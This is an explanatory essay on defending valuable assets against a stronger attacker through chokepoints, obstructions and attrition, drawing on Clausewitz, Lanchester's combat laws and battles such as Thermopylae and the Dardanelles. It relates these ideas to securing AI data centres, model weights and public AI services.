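# Defending critical assets against a far stronger attacker through chokepoints and attrition

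## What a weaker defender is trying to achieve

A small force can use chokepoints and attrition to keep something valuable from a much larger one. The defender makes the attacker come through a narrow place, typically a port, strait or mountain pass, slows him there, and lets losses, sickness and expense build up until he gives up. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a roughly similar problem, since they must protect buildings, files and online services against attackers who may include the security services of large states. How much of the old method applies to them depends heavily on what the attacker wants to do with the asset.

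An *asset* is whatever the defender wants to keep, such as a port, a building or a file. The *force ratio* is the attacker's numbers divided by the defender's, so 10,000 attackers facing 2,000 defenders make a ratio of five. A *chokepoint* is a narrow place through which every usable route to or from the asset must pass. A guarded pass is not a chokepoint if there is an open track round the next hill. Where several routes exist, the defender has to close a *cut*, a set of routes whose closure separates the attacker from the asset. An *obstruction* is anything someone puts in the way to slow or stop movement, such as a chain across a harbour mouth, a sunken ship, a minefield or a locked door. *Attrition* is the gradual loss of people, equipment, money or will through continued effort. Both sides suffer it, and the outcome depends a good deal on which side suffers it faster.

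### Four ways to lose an asset

In the familiar case, the attacker captures a port and keeps it. To prevent this, the garrison needs only to be there still when the attacker leaves, and if it fails, the owner can come back with another army. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War* (1832), goes as far as to say that ground an invader occupies is "only lent to him until the decision", so long as the defending army stays in the field. He qualifies this for ground that the two sides are fighting over for its own sake, where he writes that its loss generally settles the fight unless the ground is easy to cross and therefore easy to retake. The owner can retake a fortified port, but this is harder because the captor now has the walls.

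Destroying an asset is much easier for the attacker than holding or stealing it. He has to reach it only once, in person or with a weapon, and need not stay or carry anything home. Delay helps only if it keeps him out of range until someone stops him. The defender can also rely on distance, stronger construction and spares. The size of the loss depends on how long the defender needs to rebuild.

An attacker can also stop an asset from working without damaging or capturing it, as a blockade does to a port. Denial of use generally lasts as long as the attacker keeps up the effort, so the defender needs stockpiles, another way to do the same job, and more patience than the attacker.

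Copying differs from the other cases because the owner still has the original and may not know that anything has happened. He is no longer the only one who has it, and no later victory can change that.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of taking a port, and the owner, whenever he has lost it, has a 50% chance each year of getting it back. Over a long period, the owner holds the port 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or five sixths, of the time. If a file has the same 10% chance each year of being stolen, the chance that nobody has copied it after *n* years is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty, and keeps falling towards zero. A defence that would be quite good for a port would therefore eventually fail to keep a file secret. But a copy can go out of date, so if the owner builds something better every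 year, he may only have to keep each file safe for its useful life.

The three AI assets differ in this respect. A *data centre* is a building full of computers, with its power and cooling, in which companies train and run AI models. An attacker might want to wreck it or cut it off, but would seldom want to occupy it. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, which RAND, an American research institute, describes as encoding its core capabilities. The main danger is copying, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Security engineers call the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system *exfiltration*, and a cap on how much data may leave in a given time an *egress limit*. RAND also grades protection from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as security that could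 plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. A *public AI service* lets strangers put questions to a model over the internet. Attackers can overload it or practise *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers to copy its abilities. The owner cannot simply close off access, because customers reach the service the same way attackers do.

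The fourfold division is close to the one that security engineers use, but it omits tampering. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI company's critical assets. Copying breaches confidentiality, destruction and denial of use breach availability, and tampering breaches integrity. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* likewise lists malicious modification alongside theft and sabotage. Tampering has no close equivalent for a port. It is perhaps best thought of as destruction that the owner fails to notice, with the added harm that he keeps relying on the asset.

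Copying also gets harder to prevent as the asset gets less like an object. Model weights are at least a single digital artifact, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, but some of the ideas behind a model can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A defender can monitor the points where data leaves the network for a very large file, but can do little to stop someone from passing on an idea in conversation.

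### Clausewitz's case for the defender

Later writers keep returning to Clausewitz's argument for why a weaker side should expect to keep anything at all. Its steps are worth separating, because some apply to computers as well as armies better than others do.

Clausewitz argues in the chapter *Offence and Defence* that the defender wants to preserve and the attacker wants to acquire, and that preserving is easier, "the means on both sides being supposed equal". He claims that defence is the stronger form of fighting, so a given force is more effective on the defensive. It does not follow that a garrison outnumbered five to one will win. Defending partly offsets the attacker's numbers, but Clausewitz does not say by how much.

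Because the defender has the negative aim of keeping what he holds, he achieves it on any day when nothing happens. Clausewitz says that any time the attacker fails to use benefits the defender, who "reaps where he has not sowed", whether the attacker paused through a mistake, fear or laziness. He compares the defender to the party in a lawsuit who already has possession.

That alone would only mean that the attacker should hurry. The argument also depends on the claim that an attacking army weakens as it advances. Clausewitz lists seven causes: the attacker has to occupy the country he enters, guard the road behind him, absorb losses from combat and sickness, draw supplies over a growing distance, and besiege or blockade the fortresses he passes, while his own side's efforts slacken and his allies drop away. Clausewitz reckons that to watch a fortress near his supply line, an attacker must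 leave behind at least twice the strength of its garrison. Napoleon's march into Russia in 1812 is an extreme example of an army weakening as it advanced. The central army crossed the frontier in June with 301,000 men. Clausewitz calculates that 52 days later, before its first great battle, it had lost 105,500 of them, not counting a detachment of 13,500. At most 10,000 had fallen in battle, and the rest were lost to sickness and straggling.

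This leads to the *culminating point*, the moment when the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what he has taken and wait for peace. If he makes peace before then, he has won. If he goes on, Clausewitz says, the advantage shifts to the defender, whose reaction is usually more forceful than the original attack. An attacker who stops is also poorly placed to defend himself. Clausewitz credits defence with four advantages: the use of ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the people, and the benefit of waiting for the other side to act. An army that has halted deep in hostile country can still use the ground, but it usually has no preparations to fall back on, the people are against it, and it has provoked an enemy who might otherwise not have acted.

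Clausewitz thinks an attacker often cannot see the culminating point coming, because even good commanders have to guess at the relative strength of two armies. Morale also carries an advancing army forward, and he compares it to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop. If the attacker could see the point coming, he would stop short of it, and the defender would gain much less.

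Delay improves the force ratio for the defender only if the attacker loses a larger proportion of his force each day than the defender does. Suppose 10,000 attackers face 2,000 defenders and must outnumber them three to one to storm the place. If the attacker loses 100 men a day from all causes and the defender loses 10, the force ratio after *t* days is (10,000 − 100*t*)/(2,000 − 10*t*), which falls to three after about 57 days. If the obstructions hold the attacker off for longer than that, he will have too few men to storm the place. But if the defender loses 25 men a day, the ratio rises from five to six after 40 days, even though the attacker still loses four men for every one of the defender's. Delay then helps the attacker, because the defender loses 1.25% of his initial force each day and the attacker loses only 1%.

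Clausewitz also lists things that strengthen an advancing army: the defender's losses, captured stores and provinces, food taken from the country, allies of the defender who change sides, and a defender who loses heart. He believed that, on balance, advancing usually weakens the attacker, though not always.

This argument fits the defence of a single asset badly. Clausewitz had the invasion of a country in mind, and an attacker who wants only one fortress may never overextend himself. Clausewitz also says that in wars with limited aims a siege is attractive because it is real progress that does not steadily drain the force "like every other advance of the offensive". This makes the culminating point harder to apply to a port. But he remarks a page later that most sieges fail for want of means, generally because the means are hard to transport, and this partly answers the objection. A besieger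 far from home and supplied entirely by sea loses strength even if he never moves his camp.

Clausewitz's argument also assumes that the defender hits back. He called defence a shield made of well-aimed blows and thought a war in which one side only parried would be absurd. He warned that a defender who gains an important advantage and fails to strike back exposes himself to certain destruction. Plenty of weak defenders cannot strike back, and a company guarding a building or a file generally has no lawful way to do so. The attacker's losses then have to come from his own exertions and from the obstacles, and he can break off when he likes. Clausewitz's conclusion is therefore weaker for these defenders.

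### The attacker's choice of time and place

The main objection to this strategy is that the attacker chooses when and where to attack, and with how much force. The defender has to spread its forces thin to be ready everywhere at all times, so an attacker who concentrates everything on one place on one night might turn a five-to-one overall advantage into thirty to one at the breach.

Clausewitz gives the objection good support. In *On War*'s chapter *Superiority of Numbers*, he says strategy fixes the point, time and numerical force of a battle, which the attacker seems to control. He accepts that only the attacker can choose to envelop, as long as one side moves and the other stands still. He also recounts how attackers gained the upper hand three times. They first learned to manoeuvre faster, and then to cross broken ground in separate columns and turn the defender's flank. When defenders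 stretched their lines to prevent that, attackers massed at a few points and broke through. The defence recovered each time by changing its method. The last time, it kept most of its troops concentrated and hidden until the attacker had revealed his plan.

He answers the problem of place by arguing that the attacker is less free to choose a route than he appears. Some objectives are worth more than others and some roads to them are better, so a defender on the best road can predict fairly well where the enemy will come. The attacker can go round, since the cultivated parts of Europe always had another road. But going round "costs a sacrifice" because he gives up the better road and marches on with an undefeated army at his side, never sure when it will strike. This argument is persuasive if the defender's army can come out and attack. A garrison too weak to leave its walls poses no such threat,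 and an attacker can walk past it with little risk.

According to *On War*, the defender in a serious invasion plays "the last hand", because the attacker's stores and equipment take so long to collect that the defender can see them and respond. In campaigns with small aims, the attacker has this advantage, because the defender has to commit himself first and finds it hard to judge what the attacker intends. Both claims can be right, because the defender moves last when the preparations for an attack are large, slow and visible, as they are for a fleet with siege guns. He moves first when they are small or easy to hide, as they usually are for a burglary or a computer intrusion.

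A weaker defender therefore has to create the conditions under which Clausewitz's argument holds. He must be ready before there is any sign of an attack, which is why Clausewitz says that the weak side should always be armed. He must lose a smaller share of his strength than the attacker loses in the same time, which usually requires better food, better shelter and some prospect of relief. Both waiting and trying again must use up the attacker's resources, because the defender gains nothing by waiting for the culminating point of a thief who uses few resources and can come back next week. The asset must also outlast the attacker's effort, so this defense can't protect an asset that a single breach would permanently destroy or compromise. And there must be no easy way around the obstacle, because an attacker who can bypass it avoids all the other burdens.

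## Narrow approaches and the ways round them

A narrow place helps an outnumbered defender because only so many attackers fit into it at once, and the rest have to wait behind them. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple mathematical models that give an idea of how much this helps. They fit real battles less well than their fame suggests, but they show where the defender's advantage comes from.

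### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose that two forces with guns meet on open ground, where every man can fire at every enemy. Let *A* be the number of attackers still fighting and *D* the number of defenders. Each attacker puts *k* defenders out of action per hour, and each defender puts *m* attackers out of action per hour. The attackers therefore lose *mD* men an hour and the defenders lose *kA*:

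d*A*/d*t* = −*mD* and d*D*/d*t* = −*kA*

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gets from here to the *square law* in two steps. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *kA* d*A* = *mD* d*D*. Integrating both sides then gives

*kA*² − *mD*² = constant

Because this quantity stays constant throughout the battle, its starting value determines who wins. If it is positive, only the defenders can fall to zero. MacKay calls *kA*² and *mD*² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Doubling a side's numbers multiplies its strength by four, while doubling each man's effectiveness only doubles it. Numbers matter so much because a larger force both kills faster and takes longer to kill.

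Now suppose that the two sides meet in a lane where only *w* men from each side can fight at a time, and that someone steps forward whenever a man falls. The attackers lose *mw* men an hour and the defenders lose *kw*, however many are waiting behind. Dividing gives d*A*/d*D* = *m*/*k*, so each defender who falls costs the attackers *m*/*k* men, and

*kA* − *mD* = constant

This is the *linear law*. Lanchester had hand-to-hand fighting without firearms in mind. MacKay points out that the law also covers artillery firing blindly into an area, because a random shot is more likely to hit someone when the area is crowded.

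If 10,000 attackers meet 1,000 equally good defenders on open ground, so that *k* = *m*, they wipe out the defenders and finish with the square root of 10,000² − 1,000², or about 9,950 men. That is a loss of about 50. In the lane they lose one man for every defender, or 1,000 in all. For a draw on open ground, each defender would have to be 100 times as effective as an attacker, since *m*/*k* must equal 10². In the lane, 10 times is enough. That is still a large advantage, but a wall, better armour and rested men might provide part of it.

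The lane also slows the fighting. If each man puts one enemy out of action per hour, the attackers need about six minutes to destroy the defenders on open ground. In a lane with room for 20 men on each side, they need 50 hours. The attackers still win in the lane if they are willing to lose 1,000 men and nobody comes to help the defenders during those 50 hours.

A defender can escape the linear law by waiting where the lane opens out, because many of his men can then fire at the few attackers who have come through. The square law then applies, and it favours him. MacKay shows that a force that has to fight in *N* equal parts, one after another, has only 1/*N* of its original fighting strength. If the 10,000 attackers come out in groups of 100, and all 1,000 defenders can fire at each group before the next one arrives, the two sides wipe each other out. If they come out in groups of ten, the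 defenders kill all 10,000 and lose about 51. In practice, a sensible commander would stop the attack before losing everyone, and 1,000 men would struggle to fire at ten at once. Even so, the calculation gives the defender a good reason to wait beyond the exit of a pass rather than inside it.

### How well the laws fit real battles

Mathematicians have developed the Lanchester equations far more than anyone has tested them, according to *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) from the Dupuy Institute, which studies data on past battles.

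The best-known test of Lanchester's square law is also the most favourable to it. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) applied the law to the American capture of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. He added a term for troops who landed during the battle, and judged by eye that the law tracked American strength well. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, Stymfal (2022) repeated the exercise with modern computing and found that Engel's version has an R² of 0.9937, where 1 means the model fits the data perfectly. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (1972) had also reported a close fit after revisions to the data.

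This support is weaker than it looks. Daily figures exist only for the Americans. For the Japanese, Stymfal had only a starting strength of 21,500 and an end point near zero, so a model could assume almost any pattern of losses in between. He found that the linear law also fits fairly well, at 0.9027, and that a wide range of other equations score above 0.99. Some of the fit also comes from the model's inputs, because the modeller enters the landings of 6,000 and 13,000 extra troops as known facts, and those landings are the largest movements in the American figures.

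The two laws also give different estimates of how effective the defenders were. Each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American under the square law, but only equally effective under the linear law. By Stymfal's figures, the Americans lost about 20,900 men killed, wounded or missing, which is close to the size of the whole Japanese garrison. That could be read as a long series of even duels, or as a very effective defence against more than three times as many men.

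The laws fit less well for two other Second World War battles with records from both sides, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that neither law fits particularly well or consistently beats the other, and that with the right coefficients they give about the same result. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concluded that neither law fits that campaign. For Kursk, Lucas and Dinges (2004) got a somewhat better result by counting only the troops actually fighting each day, with an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says of the attempts to fit the equations to these two battles, "They failed." Kursk remains a problem for the basic laws in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester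 Model* (2025).

MacKay also cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, in which the best-fitting exponent on numbers is 0.7, compared with 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. If that were true everywhere, defenders outnumbered ten to one would need to be only about five times as effective as the attackers. But the exponents vary enormously from battle to battle, and MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting any particular one. The poor fits don't surprise him, because the square law assumes continuous slaughter in which everyone takes part, and armies rarely keep good daily records in those conditions. Good records are more likely to describe a string of smaller fights.

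For a defender choosing where to stand, the exact exponent matters less than the simpler, fairly safe assumption that men who cannot reach the fight do not affect it. On Iwo Jima, for example, the Americans had to split their forces between the north and south of the island for the first four days. Stymfal says this did not weaken the northern attack, because there was not enough room at the front to use the southern troops.

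Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested the idea most directly in *Ant warfare*. They put 20 Australian meat ants, which always beat the much smaller Argentine ants one on one, up against as many as 200 of them. Fewer meat ants died in plastic containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor than in bare ones. The researchers also staged battles in a video game, where a small army of strong soldiers could defeat up to 50 weaker ones on open ground and nine strong soldiers could defeat up to 70 among barriers, a useful but modest gain. It is doubtful how far either result applies to a human army, which can ask local people about other roads.

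### Thermopylae

In 480 BC King Xerxes of Persia invaded Greece with an army far larger than any the Greek cities could raise. The Greeks first sent 10,000 heavy infantry to the Vale of Tempe in the north, but brought them back after Alexander of Macedon warned that the Persians could go round by another pass. They then chose Thermopylae, a strip of land between the mountains and the sea. According to Herodotus's *Histories*, they chose it because it was narrower than the northern pass, had a single way through, and was closer to home. A Greek fleet blocked the nearby straits of Artemisium to stop the Persians from sailing past.

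King Leonidas of Sparta held the pass with about 7,000 men, of whom 300 were Spartans. They were meant to be an advance party, because a religious festival had kept the main Spartan army at home. Herodotus put Xerxes' army at 2.6 million fighting men. Modern scholars usually estimate between 120,000 and 300,000, and some estimates go as low as 40,000. On the modern estimates, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by between about 6 and 43 to one.

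Leonidas camped at the narrowest point, behind an old wall. After he arrived, people from the nearby town of Trachis told him about a mountain track that came out behind his position, and he sent 1,000 men from the local region of Phocis to guard it. Xerxes waited four days for the Greeks to leave and then attacked. His troops made no progress for two days. Herodotus describes the Greek contingents fighting in turn, so the men at the front were reasonably fresh. Such rotation is valuable in a narrow place, and a defender can use it as long as he has more men than the front can hold.

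Then a local man called Ephialtes, hoping for a large reward, told Xerxes about the track. A Persian force under Hydarnes set out that evening. When it came upon the Phocians, they drew back up the hill to defend themselves, and the Persians marched past. Leonidas learned that the enemy would soon be behind him and sent most of the army away. He stayed with the 300 Spartans, 700 men from Thespiae and some others, including a Theban contingent that mostly surrendered. The Persians killed nearly all the rest. The Greeks had held the pass for seven days and fought on three of them.

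According to Herodotus, the Malians who lived nearby had discovered the track long before, and had used it to guide an army from Thessaly round the pass after the Phocians walled the pass off. In 191 BC, nearly three centuries after Leonidas, Roman troops under Cato took the same track in another battle for the pass.

What the stand achieved is still disputed. It failed as a defence of central Greece, because the Persians went on to overrun Boeotia and capture Athens, which its people had evacuated. The case for it is that it gained a week, kept the Persian army back while the fleets fought at Artemisium, and ended with a rearguard that let most of the 7,000 get away. But Xerxes chose to wait for four of the seven days, no reinforcements arrived during the delay, and the Greek fleet withdrew when it heard that the pass had fallen. The Greek victories that ended the invasion came later, at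 Salamis and Plataea. The rearguard seems the most solid achievement. The stand may also have stiffened Greek resolve, but this is very hard to measure.

The pass would probably have fallen even without Ephialtes. Herodotus puts the losses at about 20,000 Persians and 4,000 Greeks, or five to one. If the Greeks had kept up that rate until the last of the 7,000 fell, the Persians would have lost 35,000 men, less than a third of even a 120,000-strong army. The calculation is rough, since Herodotus exaggerated the size of the Persian army and may well have exaggerated its losses too. The figure for Greek losses also includes the men who died after the Persians had surrounded them, so the ratio inside the pass was probably even more favourable to the Greeks. Still, Leonidas needed either a relief army to arrive or the Persians to run into a supply crisis, and because of the track he had only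 a week for either to happen.

### What makes a place a chokepoint

Thermopylae was narrow but not a chokepoint, because a mountain track led round it. One way to define a chokepoint exactly is to draw the ground as a network, in which each road, path or stretch of water is a link that can carry a certain number of men an hour. A cut is a set of links that, if blocked, separates the attacker from the asset, and its capacity is the total that those links can carry. A chokepoint is a cut at a single place with little capacity. Two or three narrow places can serve the same purpose if the defender can hold them all at once, as the Greeks tried to do at Thermopylae and Artemisium.

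Suppose three routes lead to a fort and can carry 500, 200 and 50 men an hour. With all three open, 750 men an hour can arrive, so an army of 10,000 would need about 13 hours. If the defender closes the largest route, only 250 an hour can get through and the army would need 40 hours. If he closes the two largest, it would need 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

How much it helps to close the main approaches depends on how many people the attacker needs to get through. Someone who wants to storm the fort and keep it may need thousands of men at once, and might give up if they could only arrive a few at a time along a mountain path. Someone who wants to burn a storehouse needs perhaps a dozen, and a thief may work alone. The smallest path serves these attackers as well as the main road, so closing 93% of the capacity does not stop them. The same applies to data leaving a computer network,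 where an egress limit reduces the capacity of the routes out without closing them.

The best place to block a road network may be some way from the obvious roads. If three routes to a fort all meet at a bridge that can carry 100 men an hour, no more than 100 an hour can reach the fort, whatever the roads beyond the bridge can carry, so the defender can hold one place instead of three. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the greatest flow a network can carry between two points equals the capacity of its smallest cut, which is the set of links with the least total capacity whose removal separates those points. A defender with a complete map can therefore calculate where to stand. Some ports have a natural approach that is nearly as easy to block, such as Cartagena in South America, where a fleet had to come in by one narrow channel.

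Every extra route also thins out the defence. Under the linear law, an equally skilled attacker has to lose 1,000 men to get through a single lane held by 1,000 defenders. If the defender has to divide them equally between three lanes, the attacker can pick one and lose only 333. The other 667 defenders are then in the wrong place, possibly with the enemy behind them. Leonidas faced this choice on a small scale when he posted a seventh of his force on the track. They were too few to hold it, and their absence weakened his main force.

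Deciding which links to count as usable is harder, because a link that is closed to one attacker may be open to another with more money, more labour or a better guide, and it may open in winter when a river freezes. The map therefore applies to a particular attacker at a particular time, and a defender who has overlooked nothing on the ground can still get it wrong.

### Constantinople and Fort Montgomery

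When the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II besieged Constantinople in April 1453, about 8,000 defenders faced perhaps 100,000 soldiers. The defenders had closed the mouth of the city's harbour, an inlet called the Golden Horn, with a chain and kept their warships behind it. The Ottoman fleet could not get past the chain or stop four Christian ships from fighting their way in.

Mehmed responded in late April by having his men drag dozens of his smaller ships over the hills behind Galata, the Genoese colony on the opposite shore, and launch them inside the harbour. On 28 April Venetian and Genoese ships fought the Ottoman vessels there, and Ottoman cannon sank the galley of the Venetian commander Gabriele Trevisano. The same 8,000 defenders now had to watch the harbour side of the city as well as the land walls.

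No path for ships existed here until Mehmed made one, so nobody had overlooked it. The defenders had assumed that ships could not cross dry land, which was true for any attacker without thousands of labourers to spare. The route also ran behind a neutral town, on ground the defenders did not control. They could perhaps have foreseen the crossing, but it is less clear what they could have done about it.

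Even after the bypass, Constantinople held out until 29 May, 53 days after the siege began, when it fell to an assault on the land walls, which Mehmed's guns had been battering for weeks. The bypass must have helped him by thinning out so small a garrison, but how much it mattered compared with the guns is guesswork. On the last day, the chain trapped the defenders' own ships in the harbour, and the Venetian captain Alviso Diedo had to order his men to break it so that the ships could escape.

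The defence at Fort Montgomery failed in a different way. During the American War of Independence, the Americans stretched an iron chain across the Hudson River to keep British warships from sailing up it. The chain ran from Fort Montgomery, on the west bank, to a hill called Anthony's Nose on the other side. Fort Clinton stood on higher ground just to the south, across a creek. Breaking the chain from the water would have been dangerous, because a ship that stopped there would be within range of the forts' guns.

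On 6 October 1777 the British general Sir Henry Clinton bypassed the American chain across the Hudson by landing troops downstream, marching them through the hills and attacking Forts Montgomery and Clinton from the land side. He had about 2,100 men against 600, and Fort Montgomery's defences were less complete than Fort Clinton's. The British lost 41 killed and 142 wounded. The Americans lost 75 killed or wounded and 263 captured, and the British then dismantled the chain.

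In network terms, the Americans had cut the river route but not the land route to the men guarding the obstruction. An obstruction works only while the defender controls it, so every route to its guards is also an indirect route to the asset. The forts needed their own cut on the land side, but the garrison was too small to provide one. The forts fell in a day, although the attackers' advantage of 3.5 to 1 was much smaller than at Constantinople or Thermopylae.

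The British gained little from the attack, which was a diversion to draw American troops away from General Burgoyne's army further north. Burgoyne surrendered later that month anyway. In 1778 the Americans put a new chain across the river at West Point and used it until 1782. The British never tried to break through it. The chain may have deterred them, or they may have had other priorities.

### Finding the routes that are missing from the map

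A defender usually does better to work outwards from the asset, listing everything that reaches it on an ordinary day, than to start with how to block the enemy's likely line of advance. Staff, deliveries, repairmen, power, water and messages all arrive by some route, and each route is a link already shown to be usable. The defender then has to make a similar list for every gate, guard post and control room that keeps a link closed. This exercise would have revealed the land approach to Fort Montgomery, but the fort would still have lacked the men to defend it.

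A defender can find ways round a chokepoint with little effort by asking local people and checking old records. At Thermopylae, the people of Trachis knew about the track, and an army had already used it to get round the pass. Leonidas learned of the track and sent men to guard it, but he lost it when they gave way. So a defender who finds a route also has to check that its guards would hold. The most convincing check is to have trusted people try to get past them, with permission but without warning the guards.

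For each route that looks impossible, the defender can estimate the labour, money and time needed to cross it, and compare this with what the attacker could supply. This is more useful than simply classing the route as open or closed. Crossing the hills behind Galata would have taken a lot of resources, but no more than a sultan with an army of 100,000 could supply. The estimates will often be poor, but making them requires the defender to specify which attacker he has in mind, and to reassess the routes when a stronger one appears.

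Defenders can also roughly estimate how many routes remain unfound by having two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds ten routes, the other finds eight, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found six of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all routes. Its eight routes would then be 60% of a total of about 13, and the teams have found 12 between them, so perhaps one is still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The estimate is too low if some routes are much harder to find than others, because both teams then miss the same ones. This is a serious weakness, since an attacker may be looking for exactly those routes. A large overlap between the lists is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a small one is still a clear warning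 that routes have been missed.

A map of the routes to an asset should also include insiders. Someone who works inside can tell an outsider where the gaps are, open a door for him, or carry something out himself. Each of these links the attacker to the asset past every wall and chain in between, so closing the gates does not cut the attacker off from the asset if one of the gatekeepers can be bribed. Ephialtes was not an insider, as he had no place in the Greek army, but he did the first of these when he sold the Persians his knowledge of the path around Thermopylae.

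The defender cannot close this route completely, because an asset that nobody can reach is of no use to its owner, but he can narrow it by limiting access. Suppose 50 people have access to a storeroom, and each has a 0.5% chance in any year of giving in to a bribe or a threat. The chance that at least one gives in that year is about 22%. If only ten people have access, it falls to about 5%. If the door takes two of those ten to open, the attacker needs at least two to give in, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

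That last figure depends on the two people failing independently, and they may not. An attacker who has won over one guard can ask him which of his colleagues is in debt, and a guard who trusts his partner may turn a key without asking why. Guards can also fail through carelessness or fear. The Phocians above Thermopylae had not changed sides when they moved uphill and let Hydarnes pass. Choosing the two people from different teams, with different managers, makes a joint failure less likely, but it also makes the storeroom slower and more annoying to use.

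## Obstructions and the time they buy

A strong attacker can get through most obstructions if nobody interferes. He can cut the chain, lift the mines, bridge the river or force the lock. The defender gains only the time this takes, which is useful only if he sees the attempt and can act before it succeeds.

### Why soldiers cover obstacles with fire

Armies require obstacles to be *covered by fire*, meaning that defenders can see them and shoot at anyone trying to clear or cross them. Suppose a gun can hit one vehicle a minute. If a column takes two minutes to drive through the gun's range, the gun hits two vehicles. If a minefield holds the column there for 20 minutes, the gun hits 20. Without the gun, the minefield delays the column by 20 minutes and perhaps disables a vehicle or two.

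The U.S. Army field manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (1994) illustrates the rule with two American minefields. One night in February 1943 (the manual misprints the year as 1942), an engineer lieutenant set out with a truckload of mines to help defend a position near the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia. Nobody at the infantry company could tell him where the minefield should go. At half past three in the morning he got 12 untrained men instead of the promised 40. They had no tools for burying the mines and scattered them across a gap of about 100 metres. No American gun covered the spot. German engineers quickly cleared the road and their column went on.

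In Korea in August 1950, an American regiment laid anti-tank mines close to its infantry and aimed its artillery at the minefield in advance. When the North Koreans halted their tanks at the minefield and sent men forward on foot to clear it, the Americans opened fire on the tanks and the men. In one night, the Americans destroyed 18 tanks and four self-propelled guns and suffered light casualties.

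Training manuals tend to use examples that suit the lesson, and these two minefields differed in more than covering fire. The Korean regiment also had tanks and artillery behind it and time to prepare. But even the mines at Kasserine forced German engineers to work on foot in the open, where a few riflemen could have hit them. *Tactics 101 032* (Baillergeon and Sutherland, 2008) quotes a remark attributed to Field Marshal Montgomery that an obstacle loses half its value if the defender stands back from it. Half is a loose figure, and the minefield at Kasserine lost closer to all of its value.

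The Army's planners design obstacles to block the enemy outright, break up his formation, turn him onto another route, or hold him up where their guns can reach him. An obstacle can do any of the last three well even if the enemy eventually gets through it.

### The Dardanelles, 18 March 1915

The Dardanelles is a strait about 40 miles long that leads from the Aegean towards Constantinople, the Ottoman capital in 1915. That year Britain and France tried to force their way through with battleships, hoping to open a supply route to Russia and perhaps drive the Ottomans out of the First World War. The German admiral Alfred von Tirpitz feared they would succeed. Three days after the main attack he wrote, "We have no trumps left" (quoted in the British official history of the land campaign, *History of the Great War Military Operation Gallipoli vol.1*, online copy, 2023).

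The Ottomans and their German advisers had too few modern shells to rely on their forts, so they built the defence around about ten lines of mines. Small guns and mobile howitzers on both shores fired at any boat that tried to sweep the mines, and searchlights let them do this at night. The heavy guns in the forts kept battleships too far off to destroy the small guns. The battleships could not come closer until the mines were swept, but the sweepers needed them to silence the small guns first. The sweepers were fishing trawlers with civilian crews. On the night of 13 March, gunfire hit four of the six that went in.

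Admiral John de Robeck tried to break this circle on 18 March by attacking the forts and the small guns together in daylight, so that the trawlers could clear a channel 900 yards wide. Corbett counts 16 capital ships, nearly all of them battleships, in the official British account, *Naval Operations, Volume 2*. The first opened fire from 14,000 yards at about 11.30. By 1.45 the forts' fire had slackened enough for de Robeck to call up the trawlers. A few minutes later the French battleship *Bouvet* struck a mine and sank in about two minutes, with more than 600 men. Between 4.00 and just after 6.00, the battle cruiser *Inflexible* and the battleships *Irresistible* and *Ocean* also struck mines. *Inflexible* reached safety, but the other two sank after their crews abandoned them. Shells had also put two more French ships out of action, so the Allies lost the use of a third of their battle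 fleet in a day.

A single line of 20 mines caused almost all the mine damage. The Ottomans had laid it ten days earlier in a bay where the Allied ships usually manoeuvred, and the sweepers had missed it. For a long time the British blamed floating mines. Turner (2015), in *Sweeping the Dardanelles*, attributes the end of the naval attempt to this line, and Taşkıran, in *Battle of the Dardanelles on March 18*, also treats its laying as the decisive event.

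These 20 mines worked because nobody knew they were there, and a secret line of mines is unlikely to work so well twice. Covering fire still helped to turn damage into losses, even though the mines seem to be an exception to the rule about it. The guns shelled *Irresistible* heavily as she drifted without engines, and caught *Ocean* in crossfire while she tried to help. *Ocean* then hit a mine, and at almost the same moment a shell flooded her steering compartments, and her crew could not make repairs.

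Participants and historians have argued ever since about whether a second attempt would have succeeded. Roger Keyes, de Robeck's chief of staff, was certain that the Ottomans were already beaten that afternoon. Reports from Constantinople later described garrisons with hardly any shells and no will to continue. Corbett thinks these reports were at least exaggerated. According to Turkish figures, an average of about 70 rounds remained for each heavy gun, 190 for each 6-inch gun and 160 for each of the smaller guns that protected the minefields. The Turkish War Office admitted that modern heavy shells were very scarce, but the bombardment had permanently damaged only one gun in the forts.

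The main minefields were also intact. Corbett gives the odds against a ship getting through all of them unswept as 15 to 1, so only one ship in 16 could have been expected to do so. If the ten lines were equally dangerous, each needed to catch only about one in four of the ships that reached it, because 0.76 to the power 10 is roughly one sixteenth.

Keyes, however, wanted a proper sweeping force to clear the mines before the ships went through, and the navy was already fitting out destroyers and finding braver crews for the work. His case depends on whether better sweepers could have worked under fire from the small guns, which had suffered little on 18 March and had plenty of ammunition. The sweepers probably could not have cleared ten lines of mines, at least not without losing many boats. But the Turkish figures come from a government that had some reason to look well prepared, and nobody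 can know how the gunners would have behaved on a second day.

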